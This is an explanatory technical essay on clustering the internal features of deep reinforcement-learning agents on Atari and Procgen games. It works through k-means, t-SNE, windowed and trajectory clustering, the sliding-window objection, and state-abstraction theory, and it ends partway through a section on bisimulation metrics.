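# Clustering the internal states of reinforcement-learning agents by sequence, and what the clusters say about the policy

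## What are an agent's internal states, and what does it mean to cluster them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a numerical reward when things go well. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, training adjusts the constants in a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Such a network can play a game very well without anyone knowing how, because it contains a million or more constants but no rule about ledges or enemies that a person could look up.

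One way to find out more is to record the numbers that a trained network computes between the image and the action, over thousands of moments of play, and have an algorithm sort those moments into clusters with similar numbers. A cluster may turn out to hold moments when the player is about to jump to a higher ledge, in all sorts of scenery. This may mean that the network has something like a concept of that situation and acts on it, though that is less certain than a tidy plot of clusters makes it look. Researchers first tried this method on agents trained to play old Atari games. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024), the central study here, uses newer games whose scenery keeps changing. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it in 2025.

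### From a frame to an action

A frame of Ninja, a game in which a small figure jumps from ledge to ledge, is 64 pixels wide and 64 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 12,288 numbers. The usual network for this family of games comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) and consists mostly of convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, here three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sum is high where the patch of image matches the pattern in the weights, such as an edge. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

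*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions. Each of the three blocks of layers halves the width and height, from 64 to 32 to 16 to 8. In the basic version, the last block produces 32 numbers for each cell of the 8-by-8 grid, or 2,048 in all. One more layer combines these into a smaller set, typically 256 numbers.

That list is the frame's feature. In general, a feature is the list of activations (the outputs of single units) that a chosen layer produces for one state. Two small output layers take the frame's feature as input. One produces 15 numbers, which a standard formula turns into probabilities for the 15 possible actions. The other produces a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come.

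A list of 256 numbers is also a point in a 256-dimensional space, called the feature space, so we can measure the distance between any two frames. Frames with identical features get the same action probabilities, because the output layers receive no other input. But two frames can be far apart and still lead to the same action, and much of the difference between them may not affect the action.

For an agent without memory, the feature is the entire internal state at that layer. This is the normal case in Procgen, the family of 16 games that includes Ninja. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) designed the standard versions of the games to need little or no memory, and found that networks with memory did about as well as networks without. A single frame still leaves out some information, such as the player's velocity.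 An earlier version of CoinRun, another Procgen game, painted the velocity onto the image. The current version does not, and Cobbe and colleagues say this makes it significantly harder.

### What training adjusts

Some vocabulary is unavoidable. A state is the situation at one time step, which for these agents means the frame or frames that the network receives. The agent picks an action, the environment gives back a reward $r_t$ (often zero) and a new state, and so on until the episode ends. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

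$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set it to 0.999 for their main agents, so a reward of 10 that lies 100 steps ahead adds about 9 to the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would add less than 4. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and here that rule is the network. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy.

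DQN, short for deep Q-network, trains a network to predict, for each possible action, the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Each update moves the prediction toward the reward the agent has just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest prediction for the next state. DQN doesn't train a separate policy; it selects the action with the largest predicted value (*Back to Basics*, 2018).

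Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains the action probabilities directly. It makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value estimate had predicted, and removes the incentive to move the action's probability by more than a set fraction (commonly 20 per cent) in one round of updates. When the policy and the value estimate share a network, as in the usual Procgen agent, the same training also reduces the squared error of the value estimate.

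Neither method normally includes a term for grouping states. If the features still form groups, those groups are a by-product of learning to predict or collect reward, which makes them interesting.

### Sorting features into clusters

The simplest algorithm for clustering is k-means. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, $k$, and places $k$ starting centres in the feature space. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing.

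Suppose each frame's features were only two numbers, and four frames A, B, C and D had the features (1, 2), (2, 2), (6, 5) and (7, 5). Let $k$ be 2, and start with the centres on A and B, which is a poor choice. C and D are both closer to B than to A, so the first cluster contains only A and the second contains B, C and D. The second centre moves to the mean of its three points, (5, 4). B is now 1 away from the first centre and about 3.6 away from the second, so it joins the first cluster. The centres move to (1.5, 2) and (6.5, 5), and no more points change cluster. The final clusters are A with B and C with D, as one would group them by eye.

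The procedure returns $k$ clusters from any data with at least $k$ distinct points, even a smooth cloud with no gaps, so the existence of clusters is not in itself a finding. It also does not use the order of the points in time, so if A, B, C and D were successive frames of one game, shuffling them would not change the calculation.

With 256 dimensions, nobody can check the result by eye, and distances in such spaces are awkward to work with. Researchers have therefore relied on t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane, introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). It first converts the distances between the original points into probabilities $p_{ij}$ that are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant pairs. It then places one dot per point at random on the plane, computes similar probabilities $q_{ij}$ for the dots, and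 moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points close together, so the map is mainly reliable for showing which points are near each other. The method fits only the positions of these particular dots and gives no rule for placing a new point, so a new set of frames needs a new map from a new random start.

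How much a t-SNE map varies between runs depends on the data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran the method on artificial data with known structure. Most of their examples had the same overall shape every time, but a knotted loop of points gave clearly different pictures over five runs at one setting and practically identical ones at another. The sizes of clusters on the map meant nothing, the gaps between them often meant nothing, and 500 points of pure noise formed striking clumps when the setting for the number of neighbours was very low. Agent features seem to be among the less stable cases. When Zhang and colleagues removed half of about 25,000 CoinRun states, the t-SNE map of the features changed drastically, and a different random seed changed it again. t-SNE also doesn't mark where clusters begin and end, so somebody has to look at the map,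 decide on the boundaries, and work out what the members of each cluster have in common.

### Atari and Procgen

The Atari 2600 is a games console from the 1970s. Its games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, became the standard test for deep reinforcement learning after *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN. DQN's network receives four greyscale images at a time, each 84 pixels square, because one image doesn't show which way the ball in Pong is moving. Each game has its own trained network, which could not play another game well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games.

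In these games, the same walls and figures come back in the same places. Cobbe and colleagues complain that agents "perpetually encounter near-identical states", so it is unclear whether they learn a skill or roughly memorise a route. To show how severe this problem can be, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on Procgen games with the levels always in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

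Fixed scenes make it hard to tell why a cluster formed. Two frames can be close in pixel distance, which is computed from their raw pixel values, or semantically similar, meaning that they amount to the same situation for the task. In Atari games, frames that are similar in one way are usually similar in the other. A cluster of forty frames from the same corner of the same maze could have formed for either reason, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier Atari studies could not settle which. One of those studies, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), describes an occasional exception in Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. Surfacing with a rescued diver on board refills the air supply, while surfacing without one costs a life, yet the two situations differ by only a few pixels on the screen.

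Procgen pulls the two kinds of likeness apart by design. A program generates each level afresh, including the layout, the backgrounds and the look of the objects, while the rules stay the same. Agents need this variety in bulk: Cobbe and colleagues found that it could take as many as 10,000 training levels before an agent did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Four of the games come up repeatedly in the work on clustering:

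- In CoinRun the player runs from the far left of the level to a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms.
- In Ninja the player crosses narrow ledges, avoiding bombs, to reach a mushroom at the end. Charging a jump over several time steps makes it stronger.
- In Jumper a bunny looks for a carrot in a cave, and a compass on the screen shows the direction and distance to it.
- In FruitBot a robot steers through gaps in one wall after another, gaining points for fruit and losing more for anything else it picks up.

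Two Ninja frames can thus show different ledges against different backgrounds and still both require a high jump. If their features fall into one cluster, overall pixel distance is a much less plausible explanation than it would be in Atari. It is still possible, because some of the games use fewer backgrounds and objects than others, and a compass needle pointing left in Jumper is nearly the same few pixels in every level.

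### The comparison with words and images

The idea that a network's internal space might be organised by meaning came from outside reinforcement learning. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, which a program learns from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Words with related meanings end up near each other, so the names of the weekdays tend to form a cluster. Networks trained on photographs likewise place images with similar content close together. Zhang and colleagues take both findings as established and call this kind of clustering static, because it deals with a single word or image at a time. A photograph of a dog is grouped with other photographs of dogs regardless of which photograph came before it.

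Each frame of a game depends on the previous frame and on what the agent did. A frame that shows the agent in mid-air, for example, is part of a jump. It is not obvious what the order of frames adds to the clusters. A network without memory computes its features from the current input alone, as an image classifier does. For such a network, order can affect the clusters only through training, which ties each state to the rewards that follow it, or through a clustering algorithm that takes neighbouring frames into account.

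The clusters may also reflect information that the policy does not use. A feature might record the background colour in detail while the output layers give it no weight. Clusters of green frames and brown frames would then be real but would not explain why the agent jumps.

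## How does clustering by sequence differ from clustering single inputs?

Zhang and colleagues call the clustering in their agents "dynamic", in contrast to the static clustering of words and photographs. They explain that "state sequences with similar semantics are grouped into the same semantic cluster". That could describe the algorithm or only its output. At least four different procedures could go by the name:

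1. The algorithm assigns each state on its own, and consecutive states turn out to share a cluster.
2. The algorithm assigns each state together with its neighbours in time.
3. The algorithm clusters stretches of the agent's path through the feature space, instead of single states.
4. The algorithm clusters states by their futures, such as the actions or rewards that follow.

Procedure 1 is static clustering, however orderly its result looks, because, like plain k-means, it is unaffected by shuffling the recorded states. The other three procedures are sequence-based, though they use the sequence to very different degrees.

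### Static assignment can still give runs

Zhang and colleagues print their training procedure line by line, so it is possible to check which kind they have. For each state $s_m$ in a batch, the agent's network computes the feature $f(s_m)$, a small extra network $g$ reduces that feature to two numbers, and the algorithm picks the nearest of eight centres $e_1, \dots, e_8$:

$$k_m = \arg\min_k \lVert g(f(s_m)) - e_k \rVert$$

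This method is procedure 1. The formula contains no $s_{m-1}$ or $s_{m+1}$, and the rule that moves the centres has no time term. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule is the same as a step of mini-batch k-means. The term that trains $g$ compares all pairs of states in a batch by the distance between their features, whether the two states are one step apart or come from different episodes.

Time does enter through the agent's training, so Zhang and colleagues may well be right that the agent has learned to cluster states by "spatial and temporal relationships". The temporal part doesn't come from the clustering algorithm, which in one way helps their case. If the algorithm had included a term for keeping neighbours in time together, finding them together would not have been a discovery.

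But runs (unbroken stretches of states in one cluster) also arise easily. Between two frames of Ninja, the picture usually shifts by a few pixels, the feature usually moves a little, and the nearest cluster centre usually stays the same. A recording of almost any network would therefore contain some runs. How much we can infer from them depends on what runs a meaningless path would produce. The end of this section gives a mathematical result on that.

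### Averaging over a window

In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) wanted to draw a trained agent's policy as a small diagram, with a box for each cluster and arrows for the usual transitions between them. They argued that standard clustering methods such as k-means treat the recorded states as independent draws, and so overlook temporal information and produce diagrams with too many arrows to analyse. K-means works on dependent data, so I would call this a poor fit for their purpose more than a mistake in the method.

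The remedy, which Zahavy and colleagues set out in full, changes one step of k-means. Let $x_t$ be the feature at time $t$, $\mu_i$ the centre of cluster $i$, and $w$ the number of neighbours to include on each side. Instead of using the distance from $x_t$ alone, the windowed version adds up the squared distances for all $2w+1$ points from $t-w$ to $t+w$,

$$D_i(t) = \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2,$$

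and assigns $x_t$ to the centre with the smallest total. A state therefore tends to join a cluster when its neighbours on the path are also close to that cluster's centre.

This looks like a comparison between short sequences, but a little algebra shows that it is something simpler. Let $\bar{x}_t$ be the mean of the points in the window. Split each difference into two parts, $x_j - \mu_i = (x_j - \bar{x}_t) + (\bar{x}_t - \mu_i)$, and expand the square:

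$$D_i(t) = \sum_j \lVert x_j - \bar{x}_t \rVert^2 + 2(\bar{x}_t - \mu_i)\cdot\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x}_t) + (2w+1)\lVert \bar{x}_t - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes. The first term, the spread of the window around its own mean, doesn't contain $\mu_i$, so it doesn't affect which centre is chosen. The remaining term is $2w+1$ times the squared distance from the window's mean to the centre. The rule therefore smooths the path with a moving average and then assigns each smoothed point to the nearest centre.

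In this example, the features along a path are single numbers, the centres are fixed at 0 and 1, and $w = 1$. The first and last points each have only one neighbour, so the mean there covers just the point and that neighbour.

| Time step | Feature | Static assignment | Window mean | Windowed assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | centre 0 | 0.05 | centre 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | centre 0 | 0.33 | centre 0 |
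| 3 | 0.9 | centre 1 | 0.37 | centre 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | centre 0 | 0.40 | centre 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | centre 0 | 0.15 | centre 0 |

The static assignment switches clusters twice, while the windowed assignment never switches. Summing the squared distances directly gives the same answer, with totals at step 3 of 0.83 for centre 0 and 1.63 for centre 1.

This is an improvement if the 0.9 at step 3 was noise, but not if it was the one frame in which the player leaves the ground, because the window has then removed a real event. If the features were always exactly 0 or 1, a single visit to centre 1 would need to last at least $w+1$ steps to show up in the clusters, because a shorter visit never makes up more than half of a window. Zahavy and colleagues tried values of $w$ from 1 to 7, and at $w=7$ a visit of seven steps would disappear.

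The method uses time only to decide which points to average. Their order within the window doesn't affect the mean, so a feature that rises through 0, 0.5 and 1 has the same window mean as one that falls through 1, 0.5 and 0. Reversing the whole recording would leave every state in the same cluster.

Long runs in a windowed clustering are therefore partly an effect of the algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) report that with a small $w$ the clusters were compact, but the agent moved between them in complicated ways. With a large $w$, more of the steps stayed inside a cluster, but the clusters spread out in space. Smoothing should have this effect, because it can assign a state to a centre that is close to its neighbours in the sequence but far from the state itself.

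The modification affects only the assignment step, so each centre still moves to the mean of the original, unsmoothed points. In plain k-means, both steps reduce the same sum of squared distances, so the procedure must converge. Here the assignment step reduces one sum and the update step another, so that argument no longer shows that the procedure converges. Ben Zrihem and colleagues ran 160 iterations and kept the clustering whose transitions were the most predictable.

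Baram and colleagues also proposed a rule in which order matters more. It adds a penalty to the squared distance if the assignment would make the next cluster harder to predict from the current one. They measure this by the entropy

$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij},$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in cluster $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$. A cluster with only one possible successor adds nothing to $e$. A cluster with four equally likely successors adds $\log 4$ for each of its states. This penalty depends on which cluster follows which, so it is closer to what most people would expect "time-aware" to mean. For their Atari experiments, however, Baram and colleagues used the window.

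### Clustering stretches of path

Procedure 3 comes from *Trajectory Clustering* (Lee, Han and Whang, 2007), which studied 570 Atlantic hurricane tracks and the movements of radio-tracked elk and deer. Two hurricanes can follow the same course near the coast and have nothing else in common, so comparing whole tracks would miss the resemblance. The paper's algorithm, TRACLUS, therefore cuts each path into straight segments and clusters the segments.

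The cuts should fall where the path changes course. With more cuts, the segments follow the path more closely, but there are more of them. TRACLUS balances the two by looking for a small description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the segments plus the number needed to write down how far the original path departs from them. Checking every possible set of cuts would take far too long, so the algorithm goes along the path once, extending the current segment point by point. When the straight line takes more bits than the original points, it cuts at the previous point and starts a new segment there. Lee and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of the cuts found this way also appear in the exact solution.

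TRACLUS compares two segments by adding three distances. It drops perpendiculars from the ends of the shorter segment onto the line through the longer one.

- The perpendicular distance measures how far apart the segments lie sideways. If the two perpendiculars have lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, it is $(l_1^2 + l_2^2)/(l_1 + l_2)$.
- The parallel distance measures displacement along the line. It is the shortest distance from the foot of either perpendicular to either end of the longer segment.
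- The angle distance is the length of the shorter segment times $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. From 90 degrees upwards, it is the whole length of the shorter segment.

The last clause is needed for paths that have a direction. Without it, two segments pointing in exactly opposite directions would have an angle distance of zero, since $\sin 180° = 0$.

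Suppose one segment runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and another from (2, 1) to (8, 1). The perpendicular distance between them is 1, the parallel distance is 2, and the angle distance is 0, so the total is 3. If the second segment is reversed to run from (8, 1) to (2, 1), it covers the same points, but the angle distance becomes 6 and the total becomes 9.

The grouping step clusters segments by density. Two segments are neighbours if the distance between them is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, and a segment with enough neighbours is a core segment. The algorithm builds a cluster by starting from a core segment and adding its neighbours, then the neighbours of any that are also core segments, and so on. Segments it cannot reach are noise and belong to no cluster. The researcher doesn't choose the number of clusters in advance. TRACLUS also discards any cluster whose segments come from too few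 paths, because a single hurricane circling over one spot shouldn't count as a common route.

Very short segments can link segments that point in different directions in one cluster. This happens because the angle distance can never exceed the length of the shorter segment, so a very short segment is close in angle to everything around it. Lee and colleagues recommend cutting less often, to make segments 20 to 30 per cent longer. The method also doesn't measure duration, because all three distances depend only on where the segments begin and end. An agent that moves slowly through a stretch therefore produces the same segment as one that moves through it quickly.

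The definitions work in any number of dimensions, so they apply to paths through an agent's feature space as well as to hurricane tracks on a map. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, did this for Mountain Car, a control task in which a car in a valley has to build up enough energy to climb a hill. They ran a trained agent from 100 starting states and recorded the 64 activations of the second-to-last layer at every step. Each episode became a path through a 64-dimensional space, which they reduced to 13 dimensions before applying TRACLUS. They used paths rather than single states to capture behaviour that extends over time.

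Remman and Lekkas also changed how noise is handled. TRACLUS labelled many of the segments as noise, but they wanted a cluster for every segment. So they assigned each noise segment to the cluster whose segments were closest on average, and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. This weakens one of the algorithm's safeguards, since some segments are now in a cluster only because every segment had to be assigned to one.

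### The same route in both directions

A small example from Zahavy and colleagues distinguishes the methods well. An agent in a gridworld (a maze of square cells) has to walk to a ball and then return to its starting point. The state consists of the coordinates $x$ and $y$ and a marker $b$ that is 0 before the agent reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. The routes to and from the ball overlap, so clustering by coordinates alone groups a cell on the way out with the same cell on the way back, although the agent is heading for the ball in one case and for its starting point in the other.

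The windowed rule doesn't fix this. Suppose the agent walks along a corridor and passes through columns 2, 3 and 4 on the way out, then 4, 3 and 2 on the way back. With $w = 1$, the window mean in column 3 is 3 both times. The window is unusual only near the ball, where the agent turns around.

TRACLUS can separate the two journeys using only the coordinates. If the corridor is nine steps long, the outward and return segments have perpendicular and parallel distances of zero and an angle distance of 9, so neither is in the other's neighbourhood if $\varepsilon$ is less than 9. Clustering by futures would also separate them, since one journey leads to the ball and the other leads home.

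Zahavy and colleagues do something else: they keep the clustering method and change the feature. With $L$ for the width of the maze, they use

$$\phi(x, y) = \begin{cases} (x, y) & \text{if } b = 0 \\ (2L - x,\, y) & \text{if } b = 1 \end{cases}$$

which leaves the outward journey in place and reflects the return journey into a second maze next to the first. If $L = 10$, the cell (3, 2) stays at (3, 2) on the way out and moves to (17, 2) on the way back. The two visits are now 14 apart, and the clusters line up with what the agent is doing.

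The distance the feature puts between the two visits matters. The state already included the marker $b$, but adding it as a third coordinate would separate the visits by a distance of only 1, in a maze 10 cells wide. K-means with a few clusters would then mostly divide the maze by location, not by the marker. Even the reflection works less well near the ball. At $x = 9$ the two visits are only 2 apart, so a cluster could easily contain both the last steps of the outward journey and the first steps of the return.

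A trained network must itself distinguish some situations by their place in the sequence. An agent that walks right in a cell before reaching the ball and left afterwards must have different features for the two visits, because the features alone determine the action probabilities, but the difference can be small. If training makes it large, static clustering will recover structure that seems to require knowledge of the sequence, and Zahavy and colleagues argue that DQN learns features of this kind on Atari games. So the static procedure of Zhang and colleagues isn't necessarily weaker than TRACLUS, and it tests the network more directly because it relies on the network to separate situations that call for different behaviour.

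Clustering by futures is at the other extreme, because it defines states as belonging together if the same things follow from them. Some methods fall in between, such as the one Zahavy and colleagues used for their Atari agents. They gave each state three coordinates, two from a t-SNE map and a third that was the network's estimate of the return. That estimate is a prediction about the future, so their clustering mixes procedures 2 and 4.

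### The objection to clustering subsequences

In a well-known 2005 paper, Keogh and Lin argued that a very common way of clustering pieces of a time series is meaningless. *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* (Alexeev, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has since explained some of the reasons. The method slides a window along a long series of numbers one step at a time, treats the contents of each window as a point, and runs k-means on the points. The cluster centres are meant to be typical shapes, such as a heartbeat or a dip in a share price, but Keogh and Lin found that in many cases they varied greatly from one random start to the next.

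The trouble comes from the overlap between windows. In the series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, the windows of length three are (0, 0, 3), (0, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0). Their average is (1, 1, 1), a flat line, because the spike appears once in each position. In a long series, nearly every value appears once in each position, so the average of all the windows is close to flat. The cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, must have the same average. If one centre has a bump in some position, the others must offset it with a dip there, and there is no reason to expect real patterns to balance this way.

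Alexeev and colleagues describe three ways in which the results go wrong:

- They took 10,590 daily closing prices of Apple shares, on a logarithmic scale, and sorted windows of 100 days into ten clusters. Every centre was nearly a flat line. The clusters recorded how high the price was and almost nothing about how it moved.
- They joined 30 artificial curves, each 128 steps long, and sorted windows of 128 steps into three clusters. The centres came out as near-perfect sine waves, though none of the curves looked like one. The joined series roughly repeats every 128 steps, so the windows are approximately shifted copies of each other, and any shifted set of centres would fit about as well.
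- They generated random walks of 100 steps and used windows that covered a sizeable part of the walk. The clusters were frequently just consecutive blocks of time, which one could have predicted without seeing the data.

How much of this carries over to agents depends on the procedure. The objection doesn't apply to the windowed k-means of Zahavy and colleagues, even though it also slides a window along a path. It compares each window with a single point repeated $2w+1$ times, so its centres are flat by construction and nobody interprets their shape. Comparing shapes might not have added much anyway. For a random walk of $m$ steps sorted into two clusters, Alexeev and colleagues prove a bound on how far the centres can depart from flat, as a share of their squared distance from the overall mean. With windows of $n$ values, the bound is on the order of $n^3/m$. Zahavy and colleagues recorded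 120,000 states per game and used at most 15 points per window, which would make it about 0.03. An agent's features aren't a random walk, so that figure is only a rough guide.

TRACLUS mostly avoids this problem for a different reason. Its segments meet end to end without overlapping, so no value passes through every position. Adjacent segments of one path can still be close to each other (their parallel distance is always zero), but TRACLUS rejects clusters drawn from too few paths, which guards against the worst cases. Leaving some segments out also helps. Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues argue in *Time Series Epenthesis* that clustering a single stream of data requires ignoring some of it. Their argument casts some doubt on Remman and Lekkas's decision to give every noise segment a cluster.

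The objection applies to only some versions of clustering by futures. If the future of a state is one number, such as the expected return, there is no window, so the objection doesn't apply. If it is the list of the next 20 rewards, consecutive states share 19 of them, and the objection applies in full. Recent methods have ways around this. *QSMP* (2026), which searches a series for representative waveforms, treats two windows as infinitely far apart if their starting points are within a quarter of a window's length. This prevents a window from seeming representative just because it resembles the windows that overlap it most.

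The static procedure of Zhang and colleagues uses no windows, so the original objection doesn't apply to it, but the result about random walks does. Alexeev and colleagues show that the expected squared distance between two windows of a random walk is proportional to the time between them, and that consecutive blocks of nearly equal length minimise the corresponding k-means score. The same calculation works for single points if the walk takes place in many dimensions, with independent steps in each. Plain k-means would therefore tend to divide a random walk through a 256-dimensional feature space into long, unbroken runs of consecutive points. Zhang and colleagues cluster in two dimensions, where a random walk crosses its own path more often, so the blocks would be less clean, but there would still be runs.

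A random walk would not normally produce the same cluster again in another episode, except perhaps near a shared starting point. Zhang and colleagues show three episodes of Ninja in which stretches from different episodes, with different ledges and backgrounds, fall into the same clusters. Three episodes are not many, but this recurrence is much better evidence than the runs are.

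## Why might states that call for the same behaviour lie close together?

PPO doesn't reward a network for grouping its features, so the recurrence of clusters across Ninja episodes needs an explanation. The usual one starts from what the output layers have to compute, with one part about actions and another about expected reward. Both parts are sound, but they predict different clusters, and neither implies that any two states must lie close together.

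### Different actions need different features

The action output is a set of weighted sums. If $f$ is a frame's feature, action $a$ gets the score

$$z_a = w_a \cdot f + b_a,$$

where training sets the weights $w_a$ and the constant $b_a$. The probability of each action is proportional to $e^{z_a}$.

Suppose jumping scores 3 more than waiting in one frame, which makes it about 20 times as likely, and 3 less than waiting in another. The gap between the two scores is itself a weighted sum of $f$, with weights $w_{\text{jump}} - w_{\text{wait}}$, and it has to change by 6 between the frames. Their features must therefore be at least

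$$\frac{6}{\lVert w_{\text{jump}} - w_{\text{wait}} \rVert}$$

apart. Pixels don't appear in this formula. Two frames that look almost identical must still be this far apart if they need different actions, though the distance can be small if the weights are large.

The extreme case is the submarine in Seaquest, where the few pixels that show a rescued diver can reverse the best action. Zahavy and colleagues conclude from such cases that the best policy is often not a smooth function of the state, and that a linear function approximates it poorly. The output layer is linear, so the earlier layers must turn a tiny difference on the screen into a large one in the features. Clustering by pixel distance would group the frames with and without the diver, while clustering by a well-trained agent's features should separate them, at least when surfacing is a plausible action. Zahavy and colleagues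 add that two states can look alike and still be many steps apart, which is another reason the features should not simply follow visual similarity.

The case for putting states together is weaker than the case for keeping them apart. Two frames that need the same action can share a feature without harming the policy, and the linear output does encourage some grouping. If jumping has the highest score at two points in the feature space, it also has the highest score at every point on the straight line between them, because the difference between any two actions' scores changes linearly along that line. All the frames in which jumping is the agent's most likely action therefore lie in one connected region, however different they look.

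Many different feature vectors can produce the same outputs. The 15 action probabilities depend only on the differences between 15 scores, so at most 14 independent directions in the feature space affect them. The value estimate adds one more. In a 256-dimensional space, that leaves at least 241 directions in which a feature vector can move without changing any output. The network can encode details such as the background colour along these directions, and k-means, which weights every direction equally, might split the jumping frames by those details. The network can learn to give these frames similar features, but training does not require it.

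### Successive states have similar values

The second part of the explanation concerns time. The value of a state under the agent's policy obeys the Bellman equation,

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever might happen next. If there is no reward at this step and only one possible next state, this reduces to $V(s_t) = \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the state before one worth 10 is worth 9.99. The value output is another weighted sum of the feature, so along an uneventful stretch of play the features need to move very little in the direction that this output measures. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the argument is much weaker, since ten steps are enough to bring the value down from 10 to about 3.5.

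The equation constrains only the average, so single steps can still change the value a lot. If a jump in Ninja succeeds half the time and leads to a reward of 10 only when it succeeds, the value is about 5 before the outcome is clear and then goes to 10 or 0. Clusters that followed the value would break at this point, and a person would arguably break them there too.

This argument also applies across levels. Two frames of CoinRun that are each 40 steps from the coin have about the same value, whatever the scenery. Two frames of Jumper that are each 40 steps from the carrot also have about the same value, but they need opposite actions if the carrot is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Grouping states by value can therefore give different clusters from grouping them by action. The agent should also tend to stay in a value cluster for longer than in an action cluster, because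 value usually changes gradually, whereas the best action can change from one frame to the next.

Long runs alone would not confirm any of this, since almost any network produces some.

### Five meanings of "the same behaviour"

A state abstraction is a rule that treats several states as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered the common rules by strictness. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task. In the table, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A star on $Q$ means the agent acts optimally from then on, and $a^*$ is the best action.

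| What merged states share | Condition for merging $s_1$ and $s_2$ |
|---|---|
| The same model | For every action, the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of merged states |
| The same action values under any policy | $Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$ |
| The same optimal action values | $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ |
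| The same best action and its value | The same $a^*$, and $Q^*(s_1,a^*) = Q^*(s_2,a^*)$ |
| The same best action | The same $a^*$ |

States that meet one condition also meet every condition below it, so the lower rows allow more merging. How much merging is safe depends on what the merged states are used for. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the main result that a policy that is optimal for the merged states is also optimal for the original ones under the first four conditions, but may not be under the last.

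The last rule can merge states that an agent needs to tell apart. For example, an agent at a junction can go left to room A or right to room B. In both rooms the best action is to open a chest, which holds 1 coin in A and 10 in B. The last rule merges the two rooms into one state. A program that learns values for the merged states then gives left and right the same value, so it has no reason to go right. The rule above it keeps the rooms separate because opening the chest is worth more in B.

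An agent that has already learned to turn right at the junction doesn't have this problem. It can merge the two rooms and still act perfectly, because inside them it only has to know to open the chest. More generally, features that are good enough to represent the best policy may not be good enough to learn it. Nele Albers makes this point in *Learning What to Attend to* (master's thesis, Delft University of Technology, 2020), crediting earlier work. Walsh and colleagues also allow that methods that search for a policy directly may cope with the coarsest rule, and PPO is such a method.

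The table also indicates how far each type of network can merge states. A network that outputs only action probabilities can merge them down to the last row, if the agent's own action probabilities replace the best action in that row's condition. A network that also outputs a value estimate, as the usual Procgen agent does, can merge states only down to about the fourth row. DQN predicts a value for every action, so it can merge them only down to the third. No output layer requires the features to meet the first condition, so if a trained network came close to meeting it, something other than the output layer would have to explain why.

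### From equivalence to distance

Exact rules for merging states are of little use for game frames. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note that such rules merge nothing in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. Procgen is nearly such an environment. Clustering also needs a distance to distinguish states that almost match from states with nothing in common.

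The standard distance comes from Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004. It generalises the first row of the table, which researchers call bisimulation: two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a natural choice of weights, the bisimulation metric is

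$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,\lvert r(s,a) - r(s',a)\rvert + \gamma\, T_d\big(P(s,a), P(s',a)\big)\Big].$$

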